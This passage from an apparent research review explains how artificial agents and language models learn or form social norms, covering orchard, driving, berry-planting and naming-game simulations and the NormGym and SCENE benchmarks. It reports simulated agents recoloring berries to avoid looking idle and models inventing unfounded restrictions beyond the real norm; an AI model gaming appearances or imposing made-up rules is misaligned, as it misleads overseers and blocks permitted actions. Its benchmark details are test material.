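The paper does not explain how a rule about a situation that never arises could gain support, but the planning model offers a likely explanation. An agent who would be frozen in place above 55% has a strong reason to keep the river clean, so the imaginary rule predicts the cleaning that the learner sees. A café newcomer could make the same mistake if the staff wiped the tables so promptly that nobody ever sat at a dirty one. She might decide that sitting at a dirty table was forbidden, when the real rule was that the staff had to wipe the tables.

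### Overlapping rules, all believed at once

Many of the 68 candidates are near-copies. The cleaner's duty appears seven times, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. Anyone who cleans whenever the river passes 30% also complies with the other six versions. If only one of the seven were a real norm and the learner accepted them all, its precision for that group would be 1 in 7.

A learner that evaluated the rules together could avoid this through what statisticians call explaining away. For example, given a known rule about red objects, the ownership robot had no reason to infer that a red mug had an owner. The mean-field shortcut prevents explaining away because it evaluates each norm as if it were the only one.

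Two rules from the list differ in breadth. The broad one forbids taking any apple on someone else's land, and the narrow one forbids this only if fewer than three other apples grow around it. Suppose the broad rule is the real one, each rule starts at a probability of 5%, and each apple left alone multiplies the odds of any rule that covers it by 1.86, as in the earlier example. (An agent that would break both rules gets a single penalty.) The learner sees ten apples left alone in thin patches, which both rules cover, and then ten more in dense patches, which only the broad rule covers.

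| Evidence so far | Broad rule, weighed together | Narrow rule, weighed together | Broad rule, judged alone | Narrow rule, judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Ten apples in thin patches | 50% | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Ten more in dense patches | over 99% | 5% | over 99% | 96% |

After the thin patches, a learner that weighs the rules together is almost sure that one of them holds, but gives only a 2.5% chance that both do. The mean-field learner puts that chance at 93%. The dense patches then resolve the uncertainty for the first learner, which lowers the narrow rule's probability to its starting value. The mean-field learner leaves it at 96%, because the narrow rule makes no prediction about dense patches and so the new evidence doesn't count against it.

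This mistake would do little harm. Anyone who obeys the broad rule also obeys the narrow one, and because the framework defines belief in a norm as belief that people comply with it, the learner isn't wrong. A rule against moving when the river is dirty would do more harm, because it would stop the learner from doing something permitted. Both kinds of error lower the precision figures equally. Cranefield and Dhiman's scoring method, which is based on the behavior that the learned norms permit, would have distinguished them.

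Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest forming beliefs about each norm separately, then combining them into joint beliefs about larger sets of norms, but they did not test this. Planning also adds computation, because the learner has to predict how each agent would behave under each candidate norm. They acknowledge that their method takes much more computation than model-free learning.

### Were the norms worth having?

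Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used the orchard to test whether a set of norms leaves everyone better off. With the same four agents, they compared a community whose experienced members practiced all five norms with one whose members practiced none. The share of bare fields, where apples no longer grow back, rose quickly without norms but stayed low with them. In the community with norms, the group's total reward also kept climbing.

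Most of the benefit seems to have come from cleaning. The rule against picking apples in thin patches had little effect, perhaps because agents lost about as much by passing up those apples as they gained from a healthier orchard.

This comparison is more informative about the norms than about the learning. Three of the four agents knew the norms from the start, and there was no condition in which the fourth failed to learn them. This makes it hard to tell how much the learner's compliance helped or how much its false norms hurt.

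### Passing norms to the next generation

A café can keep its rules for decades while all its customers change. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether their learners could also preserve norms this way by giving six agents limited lifespans and staggered ages. Each role had an older and a younger agent. Three experienced agents supplied the norms at the start. Whenever an agent died, a newcomer took over its role, starting with a 5% belief in each norm. All the agents chose which norms to obey by sampling.

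The prohibition against overpicking survived even when agents lived only 50 steps, and every agent could learn it from the other five. The obligations died out even when agents lived 600 steps, which surprised the researchers because a learner in the first experiment had picked up most obligations in 300 steps.

Part of the explanation is that obligations depended on roles. A young cleaner could learn what cleaners must do from only one other cleaner, and only when the river was dirty. Sampling probably made the problem worse. Each agent redrew its norms every 10 steps, and if it failed to redraw an obligation it was carrying out, it gave up and went back to collecting apples. If an obligation takes 30 steps, an agent that is 80% sure of it has to draw it three times in a row to finish, which happens 51% of the time. An agent that is 50% sure finishes about one time in eight.

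Onlookers assume that everyone knows the norms for certain, so they take each abandoned attempt to comply as evidence that the duty doesn't exist. As their belief in the duty weakens, they abandon more attempts themselves, and the next generation sees even less compliance. The same assumption was true in the first experiment and helped the learner, but here it misleads onlookers.

People can lose complicated norms too, though not necessarily in this way. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) had pairs of strangers choose among six virtual parking spots that varied in color and price. Players paid heavily if they picked the same spot, but both got a discount if they picked different spots of the same color. Earlier pairs had invented procedures for this, such as choosing the cheapest color with at least two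 spots and taking turns at getting the cheaper spot.

The researchers taught such procedures to 1,348 new participants, checked that each had learned theirs, and paired them with partners who had learned either the same procedure or a different one. When both partners had learned the same procedure and could discuss their plans halfway through, 59% of pairs kept following it faithfully. When partners had learned different procedures and could not talk, some coordinated on a simpler, less fair version without turn-taking, in which one person always got the better spot. A single chance to talk was enough to preserve the complex procedures well, even between partners who had learned different ones.

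These procedures are closer to conventions than to norms, since nobody enforced them. But the experiment suggests that the orchard lacks a way to ask questions. Yu and Thompson's participants could clear up a misunderstanding by asking, whereas a young cleaner that sees an older one turn back from the river has no way to find out why.

### Norms out of nothing

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed the experienced agents. Three learners, one in each role, started with a 5% belief in every candidate norm, and there were no existing norms to learn. With 68 candidates, an agent that samples at those odds begins by obeying three or four rules, effectively chosen at random. The others see it comply, assume that it knows something, and become more likely to try the same rules.

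Over 300 steps, the agents settled on shared norms. The researchers tracked this by comparing two averages of the agents' beliefs. If two agents are 95% sure of a norm and the third gives it 1%, the ordinary average is 64%, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three beliefs multiplied together, is only 21%. In the experiment, the ordinary average rose gradually and then the geometric mean rose sharply, which means the last doubters had accepted the norms.

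Many of the norms they agreed on served no purpose. The paper's table of the most common ones labels their frequencies as percentages below 1%, but the figures match counts out of the 13 runs. If so, a duty for egalitarians to clean the river when it was over 30% dirty and a ban on moving when it was over 55% dirty each emerged in 8 runs. A ban on moving while facing east emerged in 6.

The process does not select for useful rules. A rule spreads if agents happen to try it and others can see them complying. It then persists, even if it benefits nobody, because agents are built to be worse off when they break a rule they believe in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect that agents that chose more strategically when to comply would end up with better norms. It is also debatable whether these rules are norms. If a norm has to be backed by people's reactions, the agents have come to believe in norms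 that nobody would enforce.

Something similar may happen among people. Partington, Kamtekar and Nichols (2025), in *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, found that a group that at first regards an action as merely inadvisable can come to regard it as impermissible and deserving of punishment over generations of learners. The same kind of misreading is an error in the orchard, where the learner's task is to recover someone else's norms, but it may be one of the ways norms begin in a community that has none yet.

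Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, adapted the method to a simulation based on records from a vertigo clinic in Rostov-on-Don. Two real protocols were in force: doctors had to use three standard diagnostic tests, and chief and assistant doctors had to attend regular teaching sessions. In each experiment, the learners considered these protocols alongside six decoys drawn from a pool of 30.

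Li and colleagues kept the mean-field update but added "practice verification," in which agents try out the norms they are considering and adjust their beliefs according to how well each works. They made other changes to smooth out sudden jumps in belief. The agents learned both protocols without coming to believe strongly in any decoy.

That result does less to solve the orchard's problem than it seems to. The simulation rewarded agents 1 unit for following either protocol and penalized them 3 units or 1 for failing to, so agents could more or less tell whether a norm was real by trying it. Agents using the same test would reject the café's back-door rule, which has no benefit to discover, unless they counted other people's hisses among the results.

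### What sanctions would add

None of the orchard experiments includes a sanction. The list of candidate norms includes a rule that agents must punish violators, but the experienced agents did not follow it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say they wanted to study how agents learn what the norms are, separately from why agents follow them. They consider the second question less pressing for machines, since designers can often build in a motivation to comply.

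The paper describes several ways to add sanctions. The simulator already has a beam that agents can fire at one another. Agents could also learn to retaliate, for example by taking apples from a thief, or the community could have a norm that obliges its members to punish violations. A sanction would then give a learner both evidence that a norm exists and a reason to obey it, and researchers could vary the strength of each effect separately.

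Sanctions would probably help with some of the learner's mistakes more than others. If the cleaners reacted angrily whenever a farmer failed to pay, the learner would have direct evidence of a duty that is hard to detect from compliance alone. If agents moved about facing east and nobody objected, the learner's growing belief that this is banned should weaken. But if a ban on moving beside the river applies only when the river is dirtier than it ever gets, the learner would never see anyone punished, or go unpunished, for breaking it. The learner would also still infer overlapping rules, because a learner that judges each norm separately would count the same punishment as evidence for every rule that covers the offense.

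*NormGym* has since put language models in a similar world with public sanctions. The models learn hardly anything from other agents' compliance, which was the only evidence the orchard learner had.

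## How do norms form among agents that learn by trial and error?

The orchard learners who ended up sharing rules that nobody had given them had a head start, because each began with a list of candidate rules and assumed that the others were already following some of them. An agent that learns by trial and error starts with neither. It repeats actions that were rewarded and drops those that weren't. A group of such agents can still arrive at a shared pattern of behavior, but how easily they do so depends on who is worse off when someone departs from it.

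### Which side of the road?

A driver who keeps left while everyone else keeps right risks a collision, even if nobody punishes him. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau modeled situations like this, where several patterns of behavior would work equally well. Agents repeatedly play the same short game with many different partners and learn from the results. Sen and Airiau call this social learning, to distinguish it from learning to play against one familiar opponent.

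Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, applied the model to the rules of the road. When two drivers meet, each gets 4 points if they keep to the same side and loses 1 if they don't. Drivers see only their own encounters. They also can't recognize one another, so each needs a way of driving that works with everybody.

If a share p of the drivers keep right, keeping right earns an average of 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points, and keeping left earns 4 − 5p. If the drivers split evenly, both sides earn 1.5. If 52% happen to keep right, keeping right earns 1.6 and keeping left earns 1.4. Drivers who notice the difference move to the right, which widens it, so a small accidental majority tends to grow until nearly everyone agrees. Luck decides which side wins, and over 50 runs with 225 drivers, left and right won about equally often.

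The speed depended on how the drivers learned. In a follow-up, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, compared three methods:

- Q-learners keep a running estimate of what each side pays. They agreed after about 100 rounds.
- "Win or Learn Fast" learners adjust how often they choose each side. They took about 1,000 rounds.
- Fictitious players count how often their past partners chose each side and pick the best reply. They took about 50,000.

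The last method is the closest to what the café newcomer does, and it was by far the slowest. A long tally helps someone learn a settled custom, but it may hinder them when there is no custom yet, because the old entries record drivers who were still guessing.

The drivers stood on a grid, and those who met only their four nearest neighbors agreed on a side of the road sooner than those who could meet anyone. This surprised the researchers, who had thought small neighborhoods might settle on different sides and then block one another. Meeting the same neighbors often seems to have mattered more. Sen and Airiau had found, however, that two populations may settle on different customs if they rarely interact.

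Mukherjee and colleagues also added drivers who always kept right and never learned. Adding one did not change how quickly the others agreed, but adding two or more made them agree faster.

### Looking for a rule can create one

Norms can form even without payoffs. Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann (2014), in *Why are there descriptive norms?*, modeled fashions and fads, which people follow because they think enough others do. Bicchieri calls these descriptive norms. Unlike drivers, people who follow a fashion gain nothing by matching each other, and nobody scolds those who don't follow it.

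Each agent in the model starts with a belief q that some behavior is the norm. It then looks at n other agents, counts the T who follow the behavior, and multiplies the odds of a norm by

(c / (1 − c))^(2T − n).

Here c is how reliably the agent expects others to follow a norm if there is one, and to behave otherwise if there isn't. The exponent is the number of followers minus the number of non-followers. An agent adopts the behavior when its belief rises above 1 − s, where s is how readily it responds to what others do.

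Say an agent with c = 0.7 and s = 0.7 begins with a belief of 20%. It sees ten others, seven of whom follow the behavior, so it multiplies its odds by (0.7 / 0.3)⁴, or about 30. Its belief rises to 88%, well above the 30% it needs, and it joins in. If it looks again and sees the same seven, its belief rises to over 99%.

The second look should have taught the agent very little, just as watching one man leave the café by the back on five separate days teaches little. The agents also treat each follower as independent evidence, although the followers are watching one another too. Muldoon and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but defend it as realistic, because people who take up a fashion tend to think they are among the first. They conclude that people create rules while searching for them.

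In the simulation, 1,089 agents sat in rows like a theater audience, so those at the back saw the most and those at the front had the most influence. The behavior spread more often when the agents' initial belief in it was higher, and it did not spread if they strongly doubted it from the start. These agents don't learn by trial and error, but the feedback resembles that among the drivers, because each agent that joins makes joining look better to the next.

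### When everyone would rather someone else did it

Neither kind of feedback teaches a café's regulars to refill the milk jug. Suppose each refill takes 1 unit of effort from the person who does it and gives each of the ten regulars, including that person, 0.3 units of benefit. If all ten refill the jug once a day, each ends the day 2 units better off. But a regular who skips his turn saves 1 unit and loses only 0.3, whatever the others do, so trial and error will teach all ten to skip it. Imitation doesn't help either, because people can copy a customer who skips the refill as easily as one who does it.

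If a scolding lowers its target's payoff by 2 units, punishment makes refilling the better choice as long as at least 35% of those who skip their turn get scolded. But if scolding is even slightly unpleasant for the scolder, each regular would prefer to leave it to the others, just as with refilling. A lone scolder also achieves nothing at the start, because he can't catch that many offenders by himself, so he learns to give up.

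Researchers can get around this by letting agents see or share one another's rewards. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives two objections: companies may want to keep their systems' rewards private, and people can't publish theirs at all. But both people and machines can sanction publicly, as when a human driver or a self-driving car honks. The paper's Classifier Norm Model therefore makes only sanctions public.

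### Learning what the group punishes

In the simulated games, agents disapprove by firing a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it for a while. A second hit while it is marked takes away 10 points and freezes it for another 25 steps. An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is in range. Firing counts as disapproval, and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these events, including what the agent with the beam saw just beforehand.

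Each agent has its own neural network that learns from this record to predict punishments. For a scene c, the network outputs a number Ψ(c) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/M) × Σ [z × log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) × log(1 − Ψ(c))],

where M is the number of events, and z is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it held back. Only one of the two terms counts for any event. If the agent fired and the network had output 0.9, the event adds 0.11 to the sum. If the network had output 0.1, it adds 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most.

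Training uses batches of 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished events and gives each group the same total weight. An output above 0.5 therefore means that this kind of scene draws punishment more often than scenes in general do, even if punishment is still unlikely. Without the unpunished events, the network could classify routine actions as offenses, as Savarimuthu's log mining could.

The prediction alone would change nothing. Vinitsky and colleagues also give each agent an extra reward for punishing as the group does:

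- +α if it fires and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5;
- −β if it fires and Ψ(c) is below 0.5;
- 0 if it doesn't fire.

They set β to twice α, so an agent that fired at approved and disapproved targets equally often would lose reward overall. Each agent then learns by ordinary trial and error to maximize its own reward plus this extra term.

This reward gives agents a reason to scold, which was missing in the café. The agents have no built-in motive to comply, unlike those in the orchard, which lost reward whenever they broke a rule they believed in. They comply only if they learn that complying gets them shot less often. The setup also doesn't specify what the group disapproves of. At first the agents fire more or less at random, and if by chance they hit idlers slightly more often than workers, the networks learn the difference. The extra reward then makes every agent more inclined to hit idlers, which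 makes the pattern easier to learn.

### Berries and pollution

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model on two Melting Pot games, each combining a free-rider problem with a choice between equally workable arrangements.

In the berry game, 16 agents share a field with 384 berry patches, and they can replant any patch in red, green or blue. Each color grows faster the more of it there is. A berry earns an agent 1 point, or 2 if it is the agent's preferred color, which is red for half the agents and green for the other half. The agents do best if they agree on a color, but they disagree about which, and all of them would rather eat than plant.

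The table shows how much the agents can gain or lose. The figures are calculated from the game's growth rule, with an evenly mixed field producing 1 unit of berries. They apply only if everyone eats the same mixture, and they leave out the effort of planting.

| Field | Berries grown | Points for an agent that prefers red | Points for an agent that prefers green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of each color | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
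| All red | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| All green | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the pollution game, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution much more than the other. They have to agree on which kind to clean, and each would rather pick apples while others clean.

An agent's color shows what it has been doing, so the network can classify its behavior from a single image. Planting red berries turns an agent red, and eating tends to turn it grey. In an early version of the berry game, well-behaved agents in a nearly uniform field had little left to replant, so eating turned them grey. They responded by hastily recoloring berries to avoid looking idle, and the designers changed the coloring rule to prevent this.

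The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times, with and without the classifier and its extra reward. When agents had both, the most common berry color took up more than half of the field on average, and the agents earned more in total, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The paper plots these gains without giving figures. In the pollution game, the agents became better at concentrating on one kind of pollution, and their returns rose significantly.

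The agents got these results by choosing their targets better, not by punishing less. In the berry game, grey agents and agents that planted the runner-up color became more likely to get hit than agents of the dominant color. An idler could therefore reduce its punishment by starting to plant, and a planter could do so by switching to the dominant color. The agents fired about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the pollution game. The increase may be because α was 1 in the pollution game, so hitting a target that the network classed as disapproved earned an agent as much reward as eating an apple.

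### Everyone plants blue

In some runs, the agents settled on blue, the one color that none of them preferred. If they happened to plant a lot of blue early on and punish idlers, their networks learned to classify blue planters as approved, and the extra reward reinforced this pattern. An all-blue field still feeds everyone better than a mixed one, and an agent that tried to switch the field to red would be shot before it benefited.

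This outcome is one of the better arguments that the agents have formed a social norm. They classify behavior as permitted or not, enforce the classification with sanctions, and keep to it even though a different one would have left them all at least as well off. As in the orchard, the process doesn't select for the most useful rule. But agents enforce the blue-berry norm, while no one enforces the orchard's ban on moving while facing east.

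Vinitsky and colleagues accept that there may be games in which their agents would settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. They consider this a strength for modeling human societies, but it is undesirable in a system meant for deployment.

The networks also don't account for why an agent fired. Agents sometimes hit one another to get to a berry first, and these hits are recorded as disapproval. The researchers suspect that early in training the "norm" may be only a tendency to shoot anyone competing for a visible berry. Radkani and colleagues found that human onlookers discount self-interested punishment, whereas these agents learn to join in.

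### Freezing the classifier

Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time to see which parts mattered, running the pollution game ten times for each change.

In the main runs, the researchers stopped training the classifier after a set time. The main text gives this as 50 million steps, but the appendix gives 50 million for the pollution game and 100 million for the berry game. When the classifier kept learning, returns rose sharply at first and then fell. The researchers offer two possible reasons and don't choose between them. Agents may still hit cooperative neighbors by accident after most idling has stopped, which trains the classifier to recommend punishing cooperation. Or the classifier may forget how to recognize an offense that no longer happens, and the offense then returns.

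The second possibility is that a working norm leaves few violations to observe. This only slows learning for the café newcomer, but it could make a network that keeps adjusting to recent events lose what it had already learned. A Bayesian learner doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because an uneventful period barely changes its odds.

Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves earned higher returns than agents without the model, but lower returns than agents that learned from public sanctions. The researchers think the norm was harder to learn from fewer examples. In most real communities, people don't see every sanction, so the results with private sanctions are probably a better guide to how the model would perform outside a simulation.

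Finally, they set both α and β to 0.9. An apple was then worth more than the penalty for an unapproved shot. An agent could therefore gain by shooting a competitor, but returns fell only slightly.

### Three hundred steps against hundreds of millions

The orchard learner picked up most of its community's norms in 300 steps of watching. The berry agents trained for up to 500 million steps, and most of the change in their behavior came within the first 100 million, which is over 300,000 times as long. The two learners had very different tasks, as the table shows, so this gap alone doesn't mean that trial and error is a hopeless way to learn norms.

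| | Orchard learner | Berry agent |
|---|---|---|
| Norms at the start | Three experienced agents already follow them | None |
| Candidate rules | A list of 68 | None |
| Knowledge of the world | A working model, including the others' goals | None |
| View | The whole orchard | A small image of its surroundings |
| Evidence about norms | What others do | Who punishes whom, and in what scene |
| What it ends up with | Explicit rules, about ten of them false | A score for any image, and habits |

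The berry agents spent much of their training learning to move about, find food and aim a beam, all of which the orchard learner could do from the start. All 16 were also learning at once, so the norm was still forming as they learned it. Their classifiers became accurate early in training, so predicting punishments was evidently not the slow part.

The orchard learner's planning also takes a lot of computation at every step, whereas a trained network produces its score in a single pass.

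The orchard learner was fast because it considered only the rules on its list, but this meant it could not learn any others. The berry agents have no list, but their networks can only learn norms that leave a visible trace in a single image. Neither could learn that the last person to use the milk jug has to refill it, unless someone had added that rule to the orchard learner's list or coloured the rule-breaker grey in the berry agents' images.

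To compare the two kinds of learner fairly, researchers would have to teach the trial-and-error agent everything about the world except a community's settled norms, then put both kinds into that community. Vinitsky and colleagues did not do this.

### Letters among language models

Language models need far less practice than either learner to join a game, because they can already follow its instructions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of language models play a naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word. In each round, two of 24 agents separately chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

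The researchers tested four models from 2023 and 2024, using the same model for every agent in a group. Each group settled on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds per agent for three of the models and longer for Llama 2, the least advanced. Agents also reached agreement in tests with groups of 200 and with a choice of 26 letters. No one retrained the models, so the agents learned during the game only from the record in their prompts.

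This is the drivers' problem with more options, except that some letters won much more often than others, and which letters won most often differed between models. Agents offered the whole alphabet nearly always started with A, but the bias also appeared when agents had no initial preference, so initial preferences don't fully explain it.

Ashery and colleagues traced how a group of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M in a game with only two letters, Q and M. On the first turn, the agents chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They nearly always repeated their letter after a first success and switched after a failure. A bias toward M appeared after two failures in a row, so testing the agents one at a time before the game would not have revealed it. Agents then chose M 85% of the time if their partner had just chosen M, but chose Q only 45% of the time if their partner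 had just chosen Q. By the third turn, 56% of choices were M, and the usual feedback then led the group to settle on M.

The researchers then took groups that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. With enough of these, the whole group switched. The number needed ranged from 2% of the group, when Llama 3 agents had settled on their weaker letter, to 67%, when Llama 2 agents had settled on their stronger one. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned their weaker letter even when no such agents were added. Earlier experiments with people had pointed to a threshold of about 25%. The 2% figure comes from a group of 48, so it represents a single added agent, and the agents in that test remembered only three rounds instead of five. It is therefore risky to rank the models by these thresholds.

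Critics suggested that the models might be reproducing what they had read about such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that a group following a memorized script would have ignored the stubborn agents, and that no such script would make Llama 3.1 groups drop a letter they had already agreed on. These points count against a memorized outcome, but the models could still have picked up a strategy from the training text, such as repeating a choice after a success and switching after a failure.

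When an agent in these groups picks the wrong letter, it and its partner each lose 50 points, and no third agent reacts. Because no agent disapproves of another, the groups form conventions rather than social norms by the definition used here. Ashery and colleagues list more demanding kinds of norms as a subject for later work, and cite a framework by Ren and others (2024) for encouraging chosen conventions in groups of language models.

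### Joining a group that has already settled

When a group is forming a convention about which side of the road to drive on, left and right are both correct as long as everyone ends up on the same side, but a newcomer to a group that has already settled can choose the wrong one. The experiments with drivers, berries and letters mostly show how groups come to agree, though their learning rules give some idea of how well a newcomer would learn an existing convention.

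A Q-learning driver who moved from a country that drives on the left to one that drives on the right would arrive expecting 4 points for keeping left and −1 for keeping right. At the learning rate Mukherjee and colleagues used, each trip moves his estimate for the side he chose a tenth of the way toward the reward he received. If he tries the right side once by chance, he still needs 22 collisions on the left before his estimates favor the right. Seeing other drivers keep right doesn't change his estimates, because he learns only from his own rewards.

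A Llama 3.1 agent joining a settled two-letter group would do much better. If its first guess failed, it would switch to its partner's letter at least 95% of the time, so it would probably fit in by its second round. But the game makes this easy, because the partner's choice shows which letter the group uses. A newcomer who sees a customer leave the café by the back door can't tell from that whether a rule required it or who else the rule would apply to.

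The berry agents' classifiers look more promising for a newcomer because they learn from how a group treats other people's behavior. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine self-driving cars using a database of honks to adapt to a new city's customs. The berry agents' classifiers are frozen, however, so they can't adapt to a new group. An agent that moved from a red-berry group to a green-berry one might learn to plant green after enough hits, but its classifier would still follow the old group's norm, and the agent would keep earning a reward for shooting its new neighbors.

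## Can language-model agents work out a norm they have never met?

A language model might adapt to a new group more easily than the berry agents, whose classifiers were frozen. It can read a record of recent events, state a possible rule and soon revise it, all without retraining. Three groups of researchers tested this in 2026 by placing language models in communities whose norm the models had to discover.

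### Why the rules have to be odd

Many older tests of language models cover ordinary life. Social IQa, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about familiar social situations. A high score shows that a model has learned common norms, but not that it could infer a new one.

The newer tests therefore use arbitrary norms. In one *NormGym* café, customers may move only on even-numbered turns. In one debate that Wynn and colleagues set up, members replace "and" with "drendal", so a model that starts doing the same must have learned it from the group.

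The drawback of testing models on arbitrary norms is that people rightly rely on prior knowledge when they join a group. Someone who visits a library for the first time expects to keep her voice down. A model that scores low on such a test might still do well in an ordinary office, where many rules resemble ones it already knows. The score is a better guide to how it would handle the rules peculiar to that office.

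Training can also make one odd rule easier to pick up than another. In one of Wynn and colleagues' setups, a Qwen model followed a norm of opening each message with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax". They suggest that how a model splits words into pieces, the phrasing it is used to, and the examples it happened to see may all matter.

### Two hundred steps in a strange café

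*NormGym* places a language model as a newcomer on a small grid laid out as a café. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. The other five to nine agents are simple programs that plan the shortest permitted route. At least one of them ignores the norm, so there are violations to see. Agents can break the norm, but a red X that everyone can see then marks the violator for one step.

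The 50 norms fall into four families:

- Access norms (12) restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone may have to leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) restrict how or when an agent moves. One forbids moving on two turns in a row.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
- Allocation norms (11) decide who gets what. Under one of them, customers in orange shirts leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right door.

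The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it writes down its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess. The researchers then freeze the final guess and give it to the model in six new episodes, three in the same café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. For instance, if the norm forbids the bottom door, the newcomer has to sit in the seat nearest that door before leaving.

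An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both parts of its errand without a violation, so a newcomer that stands still fails. The table gives the success rates. All columns but the last are for new episodes in the original café.

| Model | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
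| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Four smaller models with freely available weights succeeded in 4% of episodes at most.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing the norm, and only a few from being unable to follow it. Opus 5 reached 95.7% of its goals, so it too failed mainly by breaking the norm on the way.

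The ranking of the models is less certain than the table suggests. Each model went through the learning phase once per norm and used the resulting belief in all six test episodes. Each model's overall score is therefore based on 50 learning runs, and its scores for some norm families on only 11. Luck could account for part of Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

The reported success rate for people is far higher, at 88%, but it counts only the best result for each norm. The researchers recruited 50 people and gave each of them two norms from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. If each attempt had a 40% chance of success, at least one of the four would still be expected to succeed on 87% of the norms. The result shows that people can solve most of these cafés, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but not whether Opus 5 is better or worse than a typical person.

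The researchers also trained model-free agents from scratch, giving each one a million steps with a single norm. The better of two designs succeeded in 12.7% of episodes. The other reached all of its goals when violations and collisions carried no penalty, but only 11% of them when the penalty for a violation was twice the reward for a goal. Under that penalty, it spent more than half its steps waiting, apparently because it had learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves to avoid.

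### Learning from one's own mistakes

To see how the language models' beliefs changed, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare each written belief with the real norm and score it from 1 to 7. People who checked a sample of 300 scores agreed with 70% of them and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly leveled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and getting punished for it.

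The models' beliefs improved most after their own punished violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after the models saw others comply. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on others' behavior and their own mistakes. The orchard learner showed that compliance can be highly informative, though that learner had a list of candidate norms to compare it with.

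In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred by step 40 that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none got a red X. The model kept this rule until step 96, when it received a penalty for a move of its own. In this café every violation draws an X, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the rule. Even a Bayesian learner that expected onlookers to punish one violation in ten would have cut the rule's odds by a factor of about 80 million.

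Models may learn more from their own sanctions than from other agents' partly because of how the experiment presents them. According to the appendix of *NormGym*, the written prompt tells the model when it has been sanctioned, while sanctions on other agents appear as marks in the picture. But the main text lists every agent's sanctions among the written information. The model's notes on earlier steps also record only whether it was punished itself. If the models read text more reliably than pictures, they would learn more from their own mistakes for that reason alone.

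But this can't fully explain the 173 moves. The prompt gives every agent's position in words, and the model's memory covers the last ten steps, so it would have had access to about 30 of these moves at any time.

Even when the models found the right norm, they often added others. Opus 5's final beliefs frequently contained four or more rules. Of all the rules it stated, 43% had no basis in the real norm and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one café it correctly worked out that the queue bends to the left, but also invented an exit route and several areas to keep out of. The orchard learner had the same weakness.

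The success rate barely reflects this kind of error, because a newcomer that avoids harmless squares still succeeds if it finishes its errand within 100 steps. Opus 5's 55.3% therefore measures how often it finishes the errand without offending anyone, which is easier than knowing what the community permits.

The researchers tried to train the missing ability into a small model, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. They used 33 of the norms for training and kept 17 from the same families for testing. The table shows the results of four training tasks on these 17 norms.

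| Training task | Success in new episodes |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0% |
| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% |

The 13.7% success rate is 7 successes in 51 episodes, with three episodes per norm. The model did learn the tasks it was trained on. Training it only to judge moves raised its accuracy from 53%, close to guessing, to 80%, but it did not succeed in any episode. When asked, it could usually tell whether a particular move broke the norm, but it couldn't use this to form a belief about the norm and act on it. None of the training made the model much more responsive to other agents' behavior. A larger model might benefit more from the training.

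### Apologies and old habits in group chats

*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested language models in group chats, where disapproval is easier to miss than a red X, as it is in real groups. The model joins as a newcomer and chats with three or four invented characters for up to eight rounds. It can send a message, react to someone else's or stay silent, and nobody tells it that there is a norm. In one group of students, for example, the norm is to respond to bad exam results with dark jokes, so offering sympathy breaks it.

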